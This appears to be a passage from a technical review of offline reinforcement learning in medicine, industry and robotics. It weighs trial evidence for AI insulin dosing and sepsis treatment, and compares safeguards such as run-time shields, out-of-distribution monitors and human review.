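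Wang and colleagues also found that past patients had better glucose control when their doses were close to those the policy recommended. Hidden confounding could explain this pattern, because doctors may depart from usual doses for patients who are harder to treat, and those patients would do worse on any dose.

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, which avoids this problem. For five days, 149 hospital patients received insulin doses set by either the AI system or senior physicians. Patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4 percent of the time with the system and 73.6 percent with the physicians, which met the trial's standard for showing that the system was no worse. No patient in either group had severely low glucose. Only one of the three hospitals appears to have had no part in the 2023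 work, so the trial tested a modest change of setting. It excluded patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, severe infections or planned surgery, whose response to insulin might have differed most.

Physicians reviewed every recommendation and adopted 752 of 760. The result therefore mostly tests the system's own advice, but it is not evidence that the system would be safe without physician review, because one of the eight rejected doses might have been dangerous.

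For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the evidence is weaker. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* reports that a policy learned from intensive-care records "was associated with a lower mortality" than the doctors' decisions. This estimate comes from old records, without a bedside test, and hidden confounding could bias it in either direction. *Smart Imitator* describes policies that recommend drugs to raise blood pressure more often than doctors did. Some clinical trials support that change, and they are better evidence for it than the logged data alone.

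The evidence for robots comes mainly from short, supervised experiments. The race car in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* and the robot arm trained with FARL both kept learning during their tests. There seems to be no long field record of how a robot policy learned offline and then frozen performs as the machine wears or its surroundings change.

### What each safeguard can detect

No safeguard covers all these causes:

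| Safeguard | What it can handle or detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training under varied conditions | Changes that the designer expected and could simulate | Unexpected changes, and harm missing from the cost signal |
| Run-time shield | Actions with a predicted bad outcome | Prediction errors and unmeasured harm |
| Monitoring for unfamiliar states | Readings unlike those in the log | Changes that leave the readings looking normal |
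| Comparing predictions with outcomes | Changed dynamics | Some sensor errors |
| Staged release with human review | Strange advice, and facts that people know but the log lacks | Fast or rare failures, and errors that reviewers approve out of habit |

Training for robustness is the only one of these methods that is applied before deployment. An engineer with a simulator can vary friction, wear or insulin sensitivity during training, as SOOPER did for its cautious starting policies. An engineer with only a log has to rely on the variation in the log or on a learned model, which may be wrong outside the data. Training for robustness also sacrifices some reward to guard against changes that may never happen.

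A shield acts during deployment, so it can use recent measurements. The 2025 action-correction method puts a learned cost model between an offline policy and the plant. The model is convex in the action, so the search for a safer action cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The method passed its tests in simulation, but the model can still be wrong about which action is safe. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) presents a shield that adapts to hidden changes in the dynamics. The paper acknowledges that the statistical argument is harder when data come from a running policy, because each state depends on earlier ones and the mix of states changes over time.

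A system can monitor for unfamiliar states without predicting harm. *HOFLON* (2025) trains a network to compress and reconstruct records of past safe operation, and its controller looks for high-value actions that stay close to past safe operation. In simulations of a reactor start-up and a paper machine, the controller did better than the best run in the logs. *Guardian* (2025) tests a guard learned from offline data by moving the safety boundary after training and measuring the time until the first violation. The guard did better than three other safety methods.

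However, a state can look familiar after the system has changed. In the worn turbine, fuel at 0.5 and humming at 4 match the log exactly. A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes would detect the wear after one step, because the humming predicted from the log is 4 and the sensor reads 4.4. This check fails if the humming sensor reads 10 percent low, because the predicted and measured values are then both 10 percent low and still agree. Detecting that error takes an independent measurement.

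Retraining on new data can correct for slow changes, and Zhan and colleagues designed their system so that operators can do this every few months. But each retrained policy needs its own tests. Data collected under the old policy may also cover fewer actions than the original log.

A person can notice things that none of these monitors measure. For example, a doctor who talks to a patient may learn about the drug sensitivity that was missing from the log. Human review protects patients less if reviewers stop looking closely. In the bedside assessment by Wang and colleagues, doctors adopted 77.5 percent of the advice at the second review. They adopted 90.2 percent in the 16-patient trial and 98.9 percent in the randomised trial. The advice may have improved or the doctors may have become less critical, and we can't tell which from the adoption rate alone.

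The chemical plant had other safeguards besides human review. After the review period, fixed limits still constrained the policy, the existing alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed active, and operators could return to conventional control at any time. People could review each action in advance only because the valves needed adjusting about every 15 minutes. A person can stop a machine as fast as the race car but cannot check each action before it happens.
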